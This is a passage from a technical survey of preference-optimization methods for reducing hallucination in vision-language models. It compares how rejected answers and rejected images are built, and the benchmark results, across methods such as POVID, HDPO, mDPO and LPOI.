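Judges can also reward qualities that have little to do with the image. In the LLaVA-RLHF experiments, reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model raised the 7B model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a general test of conversation and description, from 86.3 to 93.4, but its MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8. The researchers traced this to the reward model scoring longer answers highly even when they were no more accurate. They then gave the reward model captions and other known facts about each image, added penalties for wrong answers and for length, and the MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.1. Because they made these changes together, it isn't clear how much the captions contributed.

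GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback may have a similar flaw. Its scores for helpfulness and faithfulness had nearly the same distribution, and Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V judged answers to be more faithful when they seemed helpful. If so, it would overrate the faithfulness of long, confident descriptions.

The bias can also favour short answers. Yu and colleagues used the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model to pick the best of 64 answers by LLaVA-1.5 7B. The selected answers were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. When they divided the reward by the number of tokens, the selected answers were 3.9 words longer. Developers can catch either bias by comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers before training, as RLAIF-V's length filter does.

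### Corrections the model would not write

*RLAIF-V* reports that LLaVA-1.5 7B hallucinated less when the chosen answers in its training pairs were its own higher-ranked samples than when they were human-corrected answers, even though corrected answers are more accurate than the best of a few samples. The experiment used three sets of pairs, all with instructions from the public RLHF-V dataset. Training on the original human-corrected pairs gave a hallucination rate of 28.5% on Object HalBench, while training on pairs of the model's own samples, ranked claim by claim, gave 10.1%. Replacing only the chosen answers in the ranked pairs with the human-corrected texts raised the rate to 25.7% and lowered accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions from 80.1% to 73.3%.

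The researchers suspect that the human-corrected texts introduced superficial patterns, much like the difference in style that had ruined HA-DPO's early training. That explanation fits the mixed pairs, whose two answers come from different writers, but not the original RLHF-V pairs, whose two answers share nearly all their words. The problem with the original pairs may be that none of them began as an answer by LLaVA-1.5 7B. Muffin wrote 38.7% of the answers in the public dataset, the original LLaVA wrote 28.8%, and three other models wrote the rest. Each model has its own typical errors, so many of the corrections fixed mistakes that LLaVA-1.5 rarely makes.

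Answers from another model can still be useful. Preference pairs that OmniLMM generated and labeled reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and two MiniCPM-V models, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. Yang, Luo and colleagues designed OPA-DPO to make corrected answers more like the model's own.

A correction can also contain details that the model cannot see. *RLHF-V* reports fine-tuning its model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, which processed images at a much higher resolution. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with hallucinations rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. It had learned to write at GPT-4V's level of detail without being able to see as much, so it made up the rest. A human or GPT-4 correction carries the same risk if it adds a detail too small for the model's image encoder. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, though, and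 using a similar text as the chosen answer in a preference pair might do less harm.

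## Producing wrong answers on purpose

Ranking and correcting a model's answers both require a judge that can find the errors in them. A developer who already has a correct answer can avoid most of that search by using it as the chosen answer and writing a worse version as the rejected one. This is easier than finding errors because whoever adds an error already knows where it is.

Keeping a correct answer also avoids pairs in which both answers are wrong. Zhou and colleagues consider this especially important for images, because an answer about an image has to match it, while text-only models often answer more freely.

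The correct, or "chosen", answers usually come from existing data for supervised fine-tuning. A model such as LLaVA-1.5 has already trained on much of this data, so it learns little new from the chosen answers, and the pair's value depends on the rejected one. When Wadhawan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, LLaVA-1.5 7B's scores fell on all ten benchmarks, while DPO on the full pairs raised nine of them. GPT-4 wrote many of the chosen answers, so they can contain mistakes too.

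### Editing correct answers with GPT-4V

POVID, the method of Zhou and colleagues, starts with 17,000 random examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset for LLaVA's supervised fine-tuning. The examples include image descriptions, simple questions and questions that require reasoning. GPT-4V receives each example's image, question and correct answer and writes a wrong answer, following separate instructions for descriptions and for reasoning.

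For a description, GPT-4V should keep the main meaning but make the text false for this image. The prompt suggests adding objects that are common in such scenes but absent here, changing the number of objects or the relations between them, and changing attributes such as colour. In one example, the correct description is of two men in a small boat with a television on board. One man stands while the other rows, and the man with a headscarf is watching the television. In GPT-4V's version, the men have fishing poles, the man who was standing is sitting, and both are watching the television.

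Besides changing the facts in this edit, GPT-4V left out the headscarf, reworded the last sentence and made the description almost 20 words longer, so the two answers also differ in style and length.

For other questions, GPT-4V is prompted to change a quantity, an object or a property if the answer is short and needs no reasoning. If the question needs reasoning, GPT-4V first rearranges the correct answer into a reason and a result. It then writes a second version with an error in the reason, and changes the result only if the error leads to a different one. The rejected answer can therefore reach the right result for a wrong reason. In one published pair, the question is whether a person is standing next to water. The chosen answer mentions a lake and concludes "yes", while the rejected one replaces the lake with an ice field and concludes "no". Because GPT-4V rearranges the correct answer,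 the chosen text in these pairs no longer exactly matches the trusted answer.

### Editing with a text-only model

VaPR, by Wadhawan and colleagues, makes smaller edits and selects examples more elaborately. It starts from LLaVA-665K, the supervised fine-tuning data for LLaVA-1.5. The researchers removed text-only conversations, multiple-choice questions and requests for bounding-box coordinates, which they considered unsuitable for this kind of editing. They also removed questions about text in images, because earlier work suggests that reading text depends mostly on image resolution and fine perception. They kept yes-or-no questions, with equal numbers of each answer, and expanded the replies into full sentences. About 270,000 examples remained.

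A keyword search then sorted the questions into ten task types: objects, colour, size, background, counting, spatial reasoning, existence, general reasoning, captioning and "referential" questions. "Many" marks a counting question and "where" a spatial one. For existence questions, the search checks only the first word, such as "is" or "does". Questions that match several types, such as one about the colour of the object on the left, go into the referential group, along with comparisons between objects. Questions without a keyword count as object questions. The researchers sampled each type to make the final dataset roughly balanced.

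GPT-4o edits the answers with a separate prompt for each type. Under the prompt for objects, GPT-4o must change the objects or actions so that the answer becomes wrong, keep the wording very similar, keep the answer realistic, and alter other words only where grammar requires it. For example, "The room has hard wood floors" becomes "The room has carpeted floors." Wadhawan and colleagues preferred these prompts to general ones, which often led to irrelevant changes, extra words or a different style.

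GPT-4o also tends to reuse the same substitutes. If most wrong colours were orange, a model could reduce its loss by making "orange" less likely everywhere, without using the image. The prompts for colours, counts and captions therefore include a penalty list of substitutes that GPT-4o must not use. For colours, the list contains the two most frequent substitutes so far, and a program updates it after every ten answers. GPT-4o lists the new colours below each edited answer so that the program can count them. In one example, the list contains white and blue, and GPT-4o changes a green kitchen counter to yellow. The list limits repetition but doesn't eliminate it, since orange is among the substitutes in three of four colour pairs that the paper shows together.

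Captions need an extra step because they contain many kinds of facts. The method first extracts the dimensions a caption covers, such as colours and spatial relations, and then changes a random selection of them. Its penalty list encourages variety in the dimensions and the new values.

GPT-4o receives only the text. Wadhawan and colleagues argue that language models process text more reliably than vision-language models process images and text together. Their approach works well when the edit contradicts the original answer. If a correct answer describes a hardwood floor, an editor can change it to "carpeted" without needing the image to make the answer wrong. Adding an object is riskier. A room may contain a lamp that the description doesn't mention, and an editor without the image can't check. POVID's editor, GPT-4V, has access to the image but still made mistakes.

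The finished dataset has 30,000 pairs. In a human check of 500 pairs from all task types, 97% met the criteria for a hard negative, which is a rejected answer that closely resembles the chosen one but is wrong. If the sample is representative, about 900 pairs in the full dataset fail the criteria. Agreement between the annotators, corrected for chance, was 86% (Fleiss' kappa). Some of the published edits are subtle. One changes "pouring rain" to "light drizzle" but still says the weather is rainy, and another changes night to twilight.

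The editor can also be an open model. Wadhawan and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to build a second version of 10,000 pairs. LLaVA-1.5 7B, Qwen2-VL 2B and Qwen2.5-VL 3B performed 99% as well when trained on these pairs as when trained on GPT-4o's edits.

### Adding noise to the image

An editor chooses errors that seem plausible to the editor. To get closer to the errors of the model in training, a developer can make its task harder and record what it gets wrong. POVID does this with noise. For an image $m$ and a noise step $k$, the noisy image is

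$$m_k = \sqrt{\bar{\xi}_k}\; m + \sqrt{1-\bar{\xi}_k}\;\eta, \qquad \bar{\xi}_k = \prod_{i=0}^{k} \xi_i$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and every $\xi_i$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The product shrinks with each step, so less of the image and more of the noise remains. With $\bar{\xi}_k = 0.75$, for example, the result is 0.87 times the image plus 0.5 times the noise. POVID uses step 500.

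The noise should be strong enough to make the model rely on its expectations, but weak enough for a person to recognise the image. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a knife and a plate and the unfinished sentence "there are knife and". With moderate noise, the model assigns a higher probability to "fork" than to "plate", presumably because "knife" and "fork" often occur together in its training data. With much more noise, the most likely word is "pixel", which describes the noise and which the model would be unlikely to write about a clean photograph.

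POVID doesn't let the model write a whole answer from the noisy image. It gives the model the beginning of the chosen answer and records only the most probable next token:

$$y^{n}_{l,i} = \arg\max_{t}\; \pi_\theta(t \mid x, m_k, y_{w,<i})$$

Here $y^{n}_{l,i}$ is the $i$-th token of the rejected answer, and $y_{w,<i}$ are the tokens of the chosen answer before that position. At every position, the model continues the chosen text rather than its own earlier predictions, so one mistake doesn't lead to others. The rejected answer has as many tokens as the chosen one and usually shares most of them. Generating it takes little compute because the model can predict all positions in a single pass.

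The method can produce odd sentences. Suppose the chosen answer contains "a plate of pasta" and the model predicts "fork" instead of "plate". The model still predicts the next word from "a plate", so it probably predicts "of", and the rejected answer becomes "a fork of pasta". The model would rarely write this by itself. The method also doesn't check whether a different token is wrong. If the chosen answer says "large" and the model predicts "big", the synonym becomes part of the rejected answer.

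The model's mistakes change as it learns, so POVID produces these answers during training with the current version of the model. Its loss combines them with GPT-4V's edits. As before, $\rho(y,m)$ is the log-ratio of an answer $y$ to the prompt with image $m$. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{POVID}} = -\log \sigma\big(\alpha\,\rho(y_w, m) - \beta_1\,\rho(y_l^{t}, m) - \beta_2\,\rho(y_l^{n}, m_k)\big)$$

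The answer $y_l^{t}$ is GPT-4V's edit, $y_l^{n}$ is the answer generated from the noisy image, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are weights. The last term is conditioned on the noisy image, so it lowers the probability of the induced errors when the image is noisy. To reduce errors on clean images, this effect has to generalize to them.

### What each part of POVID contributes

Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B in two stages. The first used only GPT-4V's edits and lasted three epochs (passes through the data). The second used the combined loss for one epoch. They also tested each source of rejected answers separately:

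| Rejected answers | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | $\text{CHAIR}_i$ | POPE | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 66.8 | 12.7 | 85.90 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4V's edits | 39.6 | 6.3 | 86.04 | 2.65 |
| Image noise | 50.4 | 9.6 | 85.19 | 2.54 |
| Both | 31.8 | 5.4 | 86.90 | 2.69 |

Each source reduces hallucination in descriptions, and the edits reduce it more. The edits alone leave 59% of the original $\text{CHAIR}_s$, and the noise alone leaves 75%. If the two effects were independent, using both would leave about 45%, or a score of 29.9. The actual score is close, at 31.8, which suggests that the two sources mostly correct different errors, though the extra epoch of training may account for part of the combined gain.

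The differences are much smaller on POPE, which uses short questions. The noise alone lowers the POPE score, although the paper claims an improvement on every benchmark. The ablation also covers four general benchmarks, but its base-model scores on them are identical to the main comparison's scores for a model trained on VLFeedback, so the changes on those benchmarks are unreliable.

The main comparison supports keeping a trusted answer. Zhou and colleagues ran DPO on LLaVA-1.5 7B with several existing datasets. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ was 56.3 with VLFeedback's ranked pairs, 54.0 with the human comparisons from LLaVA-RLHF and 44.6 with RLHF-V's corrections. POVID's edits alone gave a better result than any of them. These datasets differ in size and subject as well as method, and POVID's long descriptions resemble the test more than many of VLFeedback's instructions do.

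In tests by other groups, POVID's benefit was smaller but still clear for descriptions. Yang and colleagues found that POVID reduced the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 52.7% to 33.4% on Object HalBench and from 35.5% to 28.7% on AMBER. Wadhawan and colleagues found almost no change on POPE, where the score was 85.9 before POVID and 86.0 after.

### Three ways to weaken the model

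*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduces HDPO, a method that causes errors in more specific ways than adding noise to the whole image. HDPO takes most of its chosen answers from ShareGPT4V, a collection of image descriptions by GPT-4V. LLaVA-1.5 writes the rejected answers under conditions meant to reproduce three causes of hallucination.

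The first cause is attention to unimportant parts of the image. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches, each of which becomes one visual token. HDPO measures the attention from the latest text token to each visual token in an early layer of the language model, averaged over the attention heads. It then keeps only the 500 tokens with the lowest scores, so the model has to describe the scene without the 76 patches with the highest scores, or 13% of the image. HDPO has 10,000 pairs of this kind. Most of the ShareGPT4V descriptions were much longer than the model's answers, so GPT-4o mini shortened them to a similar length.

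The second cause is length. LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates more as its description gets longer, perhaps because the text takes up a growing share of its input. HDPO takes 6,000 descriptions of more than 300 tokens, removes the last two sentences of each, and has the model continue. Because the model tends to finish quickly and add little information, HDPO starts the continuation with a phrase such as "Moreover" or "It should also be noted that", and repeats the procedure three times. The rejected answer then shares a long, correct beginning with the chosen one and differs at the end. However, if the added phrases stay in the rejected text, DPO may also teach the model to avoid them.

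The third cause is a conflict between the image and the prompt. GPT-4o mini changes details in a correct description, such as the number, type, position or colour of objects. HDPO puts the false description in front of the question, and the model often repeats the false details. These answers become the rejected responses in 6,000 pairs. The misleading text stays in the prompt during training, so the model learns to rely on the image when the two disagree.

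Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on all 22,000 pairs and then removed one type after another:

| Pairs in training | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | AMBER F1, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 74.5 |
| Conflict | 51.2 | 78.1 |
| Conflict and length | 28.4 | 78.9 |
| Conflict, length and attention | 16.6 | 84.1 |

The conflict pairs didn't improve ordinary descriptions, but they improved answers to yes-or-no questions. The other two types reduced hallucination in both settings. The number of pairs also increases with each row of the table, from 6,000 to 12,000 to 22,000, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the type of pair and how much from the amount of data.

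Fu and colleagues ran two further tests that reproduced the conditions the pairs were meant to address. When they asked for 800-word descriptions on AMBER, training reduced the share with a hallucination from 45.1% to 21.4%, with almost the same coverage of objects. When they put false details before 200 AMBER questions, training reduced the share of answers with a hallucination from 85.1% to 52.0%.

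HDPO does not check whether a rejected answer is wrong. A model that has lost 76 patches may still describe the photograph correctly, and a forced continuation may add a true detail. Fu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

### When weakening backfires

Fu and colleagues also compared their attention method with noise. They used each method to build 6,000 pairs from ShareGPT4V and trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on each set.

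| Training | $\text{CHAIR}_s$ | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 35.1 | 51.8 |
| Pairs from noisy images | 62.8 | 47.5 | 58.7 |
| Pairs from low-attention patches | 48.2 | 32.0 | 57.3 |

The noise pairs made hallucination worse. Both kinds of pair led the model to mention more of the objects in the image, but only the low-attention pairs did so without adding more false ones. One possible explanation is that an answer to a very noisy image differs from GPT-4V's detailed description in almost every way, so the model may learn to imitate that level of detail without recognizing enough of what is in the image, as RLHF-V's model did after fine-tuning on GPT-4V's descriptions. Noise reduced hallucination in POVID, but Fu and colleagues used step 800, which is much noisier than POVID's step 500 if the two schedules are alike. POVID also handles each token separately,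 which keeps the rejected answer close to the chosen one.

SeVa, another method that Fu and colleagues tested, pairs the model's ordinary answer with its answer to a noisy image. $\text{CHAIR}_s$ worsened from 51.2 to 54.6 for LLaVA-1.5 7B and from 48.0 to 59.8 for the 13B version, although both models improved on AMBER's yes-or-no questions. Fu and colleagues think SeVa does badly on descriptions because its training data consists mainly of short questions. Answers that a model writes under difficult conditions are therefore not always useful negatives.

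### Borrowing details from a similar image

In *RE-ALIGN*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) object to text edits and damaged images because they consider the resulting errors unnatural. Their method, Re-Align, takes the wrong details from another image instead. A stronger vision-language model first writes the chosen answer, and GPT-4o mini removes the parts that concern objects, attributes or relations. A search with CLIP's image encoder finds the training images most similar to the original. A vision-language model then produces the wrong answer by filling the gaps in the text based on one of these images.

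Suppose a description of a kitchen mentions a white refrigerator next to the window. If "white refrigerator" is removed and the model is given a photograph of a different kitchen, it might fill the gap with "steel oven". The new sentence reads naturally but is probably wrong for the original kitchen.

The new answer may also be right, since similar photographs share many details. Re-Align therefore compares it with the chosen answer, using a text encoder that gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. If the cosine similarity is below 0.95, the new answer becomes the rejected one. Otherwise the method tries the next image. This filter removes near-copies but doesn't check whether the new answer is wrong, so a correct answer in very different words passes. It may also discard a long description with a single wrong colour, which would make a good hard negative. The paper's pseudocode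 reverses the inequality, which would keep only the near-copies and is probably a mistake.

The experiments used 11,000 images from LLaVA-Instruct-150K. With ordinary DPO on these answer pairs, LLaVA-1.5 7B's POPE score on random objects rose only from 88.14 to 88.18, and its MM-Vet score fell from 31.6 to 30.9. Similarly, the newer LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B gained 0.10 on POPE and lost 0.8 on MM-Vet. Re-Align's larger gains came when Xing and colleagues added a second loss that contrasts the original image with the retrieved one. The answer pairs may have helped more with free descriptions, since POPE uses only short questions about objects, but the experiment with ordinary DPO didn't include a test of hallucination in them.

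### Hiding an object that the model expects

In HII-DPO, by Yang and colleagues, the model being trained writes both answers in each pair, instead of one coming from a trusted source. The method starts by creating images in which the model is likely to make a particular mistake. GroundingDINO, a program that finds objects from a text description, searches a photograph for 80 common kinds of object. The method masks one kind and runs the detector again, repeating this until the detector no longer finds it. A bathroom may then have no visible sink but still look like a bathroom.

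The model describes each masked image ten times. If at least five descriptions mention the hidden object, the image counts as hallucination-inducing for that model. This threshold separates repeated errors from occasional ones. Across several models, the typical errors were mentioning a sink in a bathroom, a boat by the water and a train on a railway.

To build the preference pairs, the model describes a masked image sentence by sentence, and a program extracts the objects that each sentence mentions. GroundingDINO, an object detector, then checks whether those objects are visible. Each pair consists of two possible next sentences for the same partial description. The chosen sentence mentions only objects that the detector finds, and the rejected one mentions at least one that it doesn't find. The detector replaces the trusted answer, but it checks only objects, so a chosen sentence could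 still give the wrong colour or number.

The dataset comes from 8,000 photographs in Visual Genome. After training, the share of Object HalBench descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 52.7% to 4.0% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. It also fell in newer models, from 14.3% to 4.2% for Qwen2-VL 7B and from 15.0% to 2.8% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. However, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's score on MM-Vet dropped from 72.0 to 69.8.

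To find out whether the model's habitual errors matter, Yang and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly chosen masks. They kept the same detector and way of building pairs but dropped the requirement that the model usually mention the hidden object. They also built a test, MOH, from about 800 masked images that mislead every model they used to build it. The MOH score is the share of descriptions that mention the hidden object.

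| Masked images for LLaVA-1.5 7B | Object HalBench | AMBER Hal | MOH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 52.7% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Random objects | 9.3% | 15.8% | 37.2% |
| Objects that the model usually invents | 4.0% | 13.5% | 18.8% |

Random masks alone bring most of the improvement on Object HalBench and AMBER. Selecting for habitual errors helps most on MOH, but that test uses the same kind of masked image as the training data. The difference on Object HalBench may partly be noise or a side effect of other settings, since raising the detector's confidence threshold from 0.35 to 0.45 while keeping the selection also gave 9.3%.

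### Are they the model's own errors?

An editor may insert an error that the model would never make. If LLaVA-1.5 would not have said there were fishing poles in the boat, training it to make that statement less likely doesn't correct anything it does. Wadhawan and colleagues found that POVID's edited answers were less probable under the reference model than VaPR's, so some inserted errors are less like what the model would write than others.

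Inserted errors can still be useful. In POVID's ablation, GPT-4V's edits reduced hallucination more than the errors the model made when noise was added to the image. GPT-4V was told to add objects that usually appear in such scenes, and vision-language models tend to invent the same kind of object. An editor can therefore reproduce common errors without knowing the model, but it will miss errors peculiar to that model.

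Eliciting errors answers the objection only partly, because the model produces them under conditions that may differ from those in training:

| Method | The rejected answer comes from | DPO evaluates it with |
|---|---|---|
| POVID, noise | Noisy image and the chosen answer's previous words | Noisy image |
| HDPO, attention | Image without the most-attended patches | Full image |
| HDPO, length | Full image and a forced continuation | Full image |
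| HDPO, conflict | Full image and a false description | The same image and false description |
| Re-Align | Similar image and an answer with gaps | Original image |
| HII-DPO | Image with a hidden object | The same masked image |

If the model writes an answer under different conditions from those in which DPO evaluates it, an answer that was likely when written may be very unlikely when evaluated. A model that can't see a plate may write "fork", but given the whole image it may already prefer "plate" by a wide margin. For Re-Align, it is unclear which model makes the errors. In the paper's text, the hallucination-prone model fills the gaps, but in the pseudocode, the stronger model that wrote the chosen answer fills them.

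HII-DPO comes closest to using the model's own errors, since the model writes the rejected sentence for the same image that DPO uses. However, it trains the model on masked photographs, which users rarely submit. The results on Object HalBench and AMBER, whose photographs have no masks, suggest that what the model learns also applies to unmasked photographs.

None of these experiments compares inserted and elicited errors with everything else equal. A fair test would use the same images, chosen answers and number of pairs, and change only the rejected answers. It would also have to match how much the rejected answers differ from the chosen ones, since POVID's noise often changes single words while HDPO's attention method produces a whole new description.

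## Contrasting images instead of answers

An image-contrast pair keeps the answer fixed and changes the image, whereas the pairs described so far contrast two answers for the same image. Training on image-contrast pairs makes the answer more likely with the right image than with a wrong or damaged one. Researchers began to use them because a model trained on ordinary pairs can learn to prefer the chosen text without using the image.

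### Learning the preference without the image

In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem using Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model that joins a SigLIP image encoder to the language model Phi-2. They trained it with DPO on 10,000 pairs from Silkie's dataset, once normally and once with every image removed. Normal DPO raised the model's MMHal-Bench score from 2.11 to 2.28, and DPO without images did about as well or slightly better. The model apparently didn't need the images to learn what it did from the pairs.

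Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, explain this by splitting the model's preference for the chosen answer into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,m)} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term on the right is the model's preference given the text alone, and the bracket is what the image adds. DPO rewards an increase in the sum, whichever part it comes from. If the chosen answers tend to be more cautious or better written than the rejected ones, the model can raise the first term for all pairs at once without changing the bracket. Silkie's pairs have many such differences, because different models usually wrote the two answers.

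The experiment covers one small model, one dataset and a benchmark of 96 questions, so it doesn't show that DPO always ignores the image. Pairs that differ only in a number or a colour probably leave fewer cues in the text. Feng and colleagues provide additional but weaker evidence. They compared LLaVA's internal vectors for original images and for copies with important parts removed, using 200 samples in all. The two groups largely overlapped both before and after DPO, but they could overlap even if each vector moved when its image changed.

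### The image-contrast loss

mDPO adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first compares the same answer under the right image $m_w$ and a wrong image $m_l$. With $\rho(y,m)$ again standing for the log-ratio of an answer, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w,m_w) - \rho(y_w,m_l)]\big)$$

The first log-ratio measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become with the right image, and the second measures the same for the wrong image. If training makes "There are four planes visible" more likely whatever the photograph shows, both log-ratios rise by the same amount, the margin stays at 0 and the loss stays at 0.693. The loss falls only if the answer's probability differs between the two images. The words "There are" are about equally likely with either photograph, so most of that difference should come from "four".

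Like the DPO loss, this one can fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely with the right image. The second added term, the anchor, counteracts this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w,m_w) - \delta\big)$$

Wang and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0, so the anchor loss is above 0.693 when the chosen answer has become less likely than before training, and below that when it has become more likely. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.1$, chosen log-ratios of +5 and −5 could give the same DPO loss, but their anchor losses are 0.474 and 0.974. The anchor encourages a positive reward but doesn't guarantee one. Its gradient is the supervised fine-tuning gradient for the chosen answer, multiplied by $\beta$ and by a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes more likely.

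The full mDPO loss is the plain sum of the DPO, image-contrast and anchor losses. Wang and colleagues tested the parts on Bunny:

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 40.3% |
| DPO and image contrast | 2.50 | 34.3% |
| All three | 2.96 | 27.0% |

The image contrast contributes more than the anchor, and combining them yields a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. About half of the improvement over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from 12 questions that contain a false premise about the image. The score on these rose from 1.50 to 4.17. That fits the purpose of the loss, because a model must contradict the text of such a question to answer it correctly. However, coverage on AMBER was lower with mDPO than with DPO. Bunny mentioned 67.4% of the annotated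 objects after mDPO and 74.1% after DPO.

Two other groups trained models with DPO and mDPO on identical data: Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025), in *LPOI*, and Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*. In the table, the first number in each cell is for DPO and the second for mDPO.

| Model | Experiment | MMHal-Bench score | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination |
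|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B | Wang and colleagues | 2.28 → 2.96 | 44.3% → 27.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Wang and colleagues | 2.14 → 2.39 | 49.0% → 35.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | 2.00 → 2.40 | 42.3% → 30.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | 2.36 → 2.50 | 38.3% → 33.3% |
| Idefics2 8B | Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | 2.48 → 2.80 | 6.0% → 7.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Liu and colleagues | 2.44 → 2.71 | 12.9% → 19.9% |
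| LLaVA-1.5 13B | Liu and colleagues | 2.65 → 2.93 | 15.4% → 20.9% |

The MMHal-Bench score rises in all seven comparisons. Descriptions improve only in the four where DPO alone leaves many hallucinations, and get worse in the other three. For Idefics2, a 2024 model that already hallucinates little, the difference is four descriptions out of 300 and may be chance. For LLaVA-1.5 7B in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, it is 21 descriptions. They suspect that their training pairs contain noise about fine details, but DPO did better with the same pairs, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

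### Cropping, rotating and masking

An image-contrast pair needs a second image that fits the answer less well. The easiest way to get one is to damage the original, for example by adding noise. The noisy image is then the rejected half of the pair, as in the image term of OPA-DPO. POVID also used a noisy image, but to elicit a wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues tested four kinds of rejected image on Bunny. With crops they labelled "0–20%", the model hallucinated in 27.0% of its Object HalBench descriptions. The rate was 33.7% with "20–50%" crops and 32.3% with the alterations used in MoCo v2, an image-recognition method that changes pictures in ways meant to preserve their content. Unrelated images gave 40.7%, no better than the 40.3% without any image contrast. It is unclear whether "0–20%" refers to the part of the image that the crop keeps or the part that it removes. Wang and colleagues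 say the cropped images contain insufficient visual information, which fits the first reading better.

In PEA-DPO, Feng and colleagues make 30 copies of an image, each with a random 9% masked, and compare them with the original using CLIP's image encoder. They use the least similar copy as the rejected image, assuming that its mask covers something important. The selection ignores the question and the answer, so the mask may cover the main subject of a photograph when the question is about a clock in the background.

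They compared this method with simpler ones on LLaVA-1.5 7B, using answer pairs from RLAIF-V:

| Rejected image | MMHal-Bench score | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask selected with CLIP | 3.03 | 1.9 | 10.3% |
| Black image | 2.90 | 2.4 | 12.3% |
| Random crop | 2.69 | 2.1 | 11.3% |
| 30% of blocks masked at random | 2.64 | 2.8 | 14.1% |
| Rotation by 10 to 80 degrees | 2.47 | 2.6 | 12.5% |

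The selected masks are best on all three measures. The order of the others depends on the benchmark, and it is unclear how many of them help at all. In the paper's ablation, the two losses used alone score 2.81 and 2.44 on MMHal-Bench, but the labels don't make clear which score belongs to which loss. If 2.81 is the score for answer pairs alone, then crops, random blocks and rotations did worse than no image contrast.

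These results come from a modified loss. Feng and colleagues drop the reference model, use the average log-probability per token $h(y,m) = \log\pi_\theta(y \mid x,m)/L$, and stop training on a pair once its margin reaches a target $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - [h(y_w,m_w) - h(y_w,m_l)]\big)$$

For images the target is 4.5, which means each token of the answer should be about 90 times less likely, on average, with the masked copy. Few descriptions could meet this target when 91% of the picture is still visible, so the loss probably keeps affecting the model's updates on most pairs until training ends, although its weight in the total loss is only 0.2. After training, the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's Object HalBench descriptions that contained a hallucination fell from 53.6% to 4.3%, but AMBER coverage also fell, from 51.0% to 46.7%. Feng and colleagues attribute the lower coverage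 to the model being more cautious.

### Hiding one object by degrees

LPOI, by Pesaran zadeh and colleagues, hides an object that the text mentions, looking first in the opening sentence of the chosen answer, then in the question, then in the rest of the answer. The detector GroundingDINO draws a box around the object, and LPOI masks the box and marks the spot with a red circle. Idefics2-8B then checks whether the chosen answer still holds for the masked image. If it does, LPOI tries another object.

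Instead of one rejected image, LPOI makes a series. With five images, the masks cover 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the box, starting from the side nearest the edge of the picture. For the answer "The person's outfit is blue", the series runs from the full photograph through images with less and less of the outfit. With $S_k = \beta\,\rho(y_w, m_k)$ for the $k$-th of $K$ images, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\log\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp(S_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(S_j)}$$

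The first factor is the probability that the full image ranks above all the others, the second is the probability that the next image ranks above the rest, and so on. With two images, the product is $\sigma(S_1 - S_2)$, which gives exactly mDPO's image-contrast loss. LPOI also keeps the DPO loss and the anchor.

On Object HalBench, LPOI lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination to 24.3% for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, compared with 30.7% and 33.3% for mDPO. For Idefics2 it reached 5.3%, one point below the untrained model. The rate on that model fell from 7.3% with three images in a series to 6.7% with four and 5.3% with five, but these are differences of a few descriptions. With five images, one pass through 5,000 training examples took 6.2 hours, compared with 4.0 for mDPO and 2.2 for DPO.

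Masks and red circles are visible artefacts. If only the rejected image has them, a model can lower the loss by learning that answers are less trustworthy when an image contains one. The series makes this shortcut harder to use, because four of its five images contain a mask and the model still has to rank them, although it could do so by mask size.

### Editing and generating images

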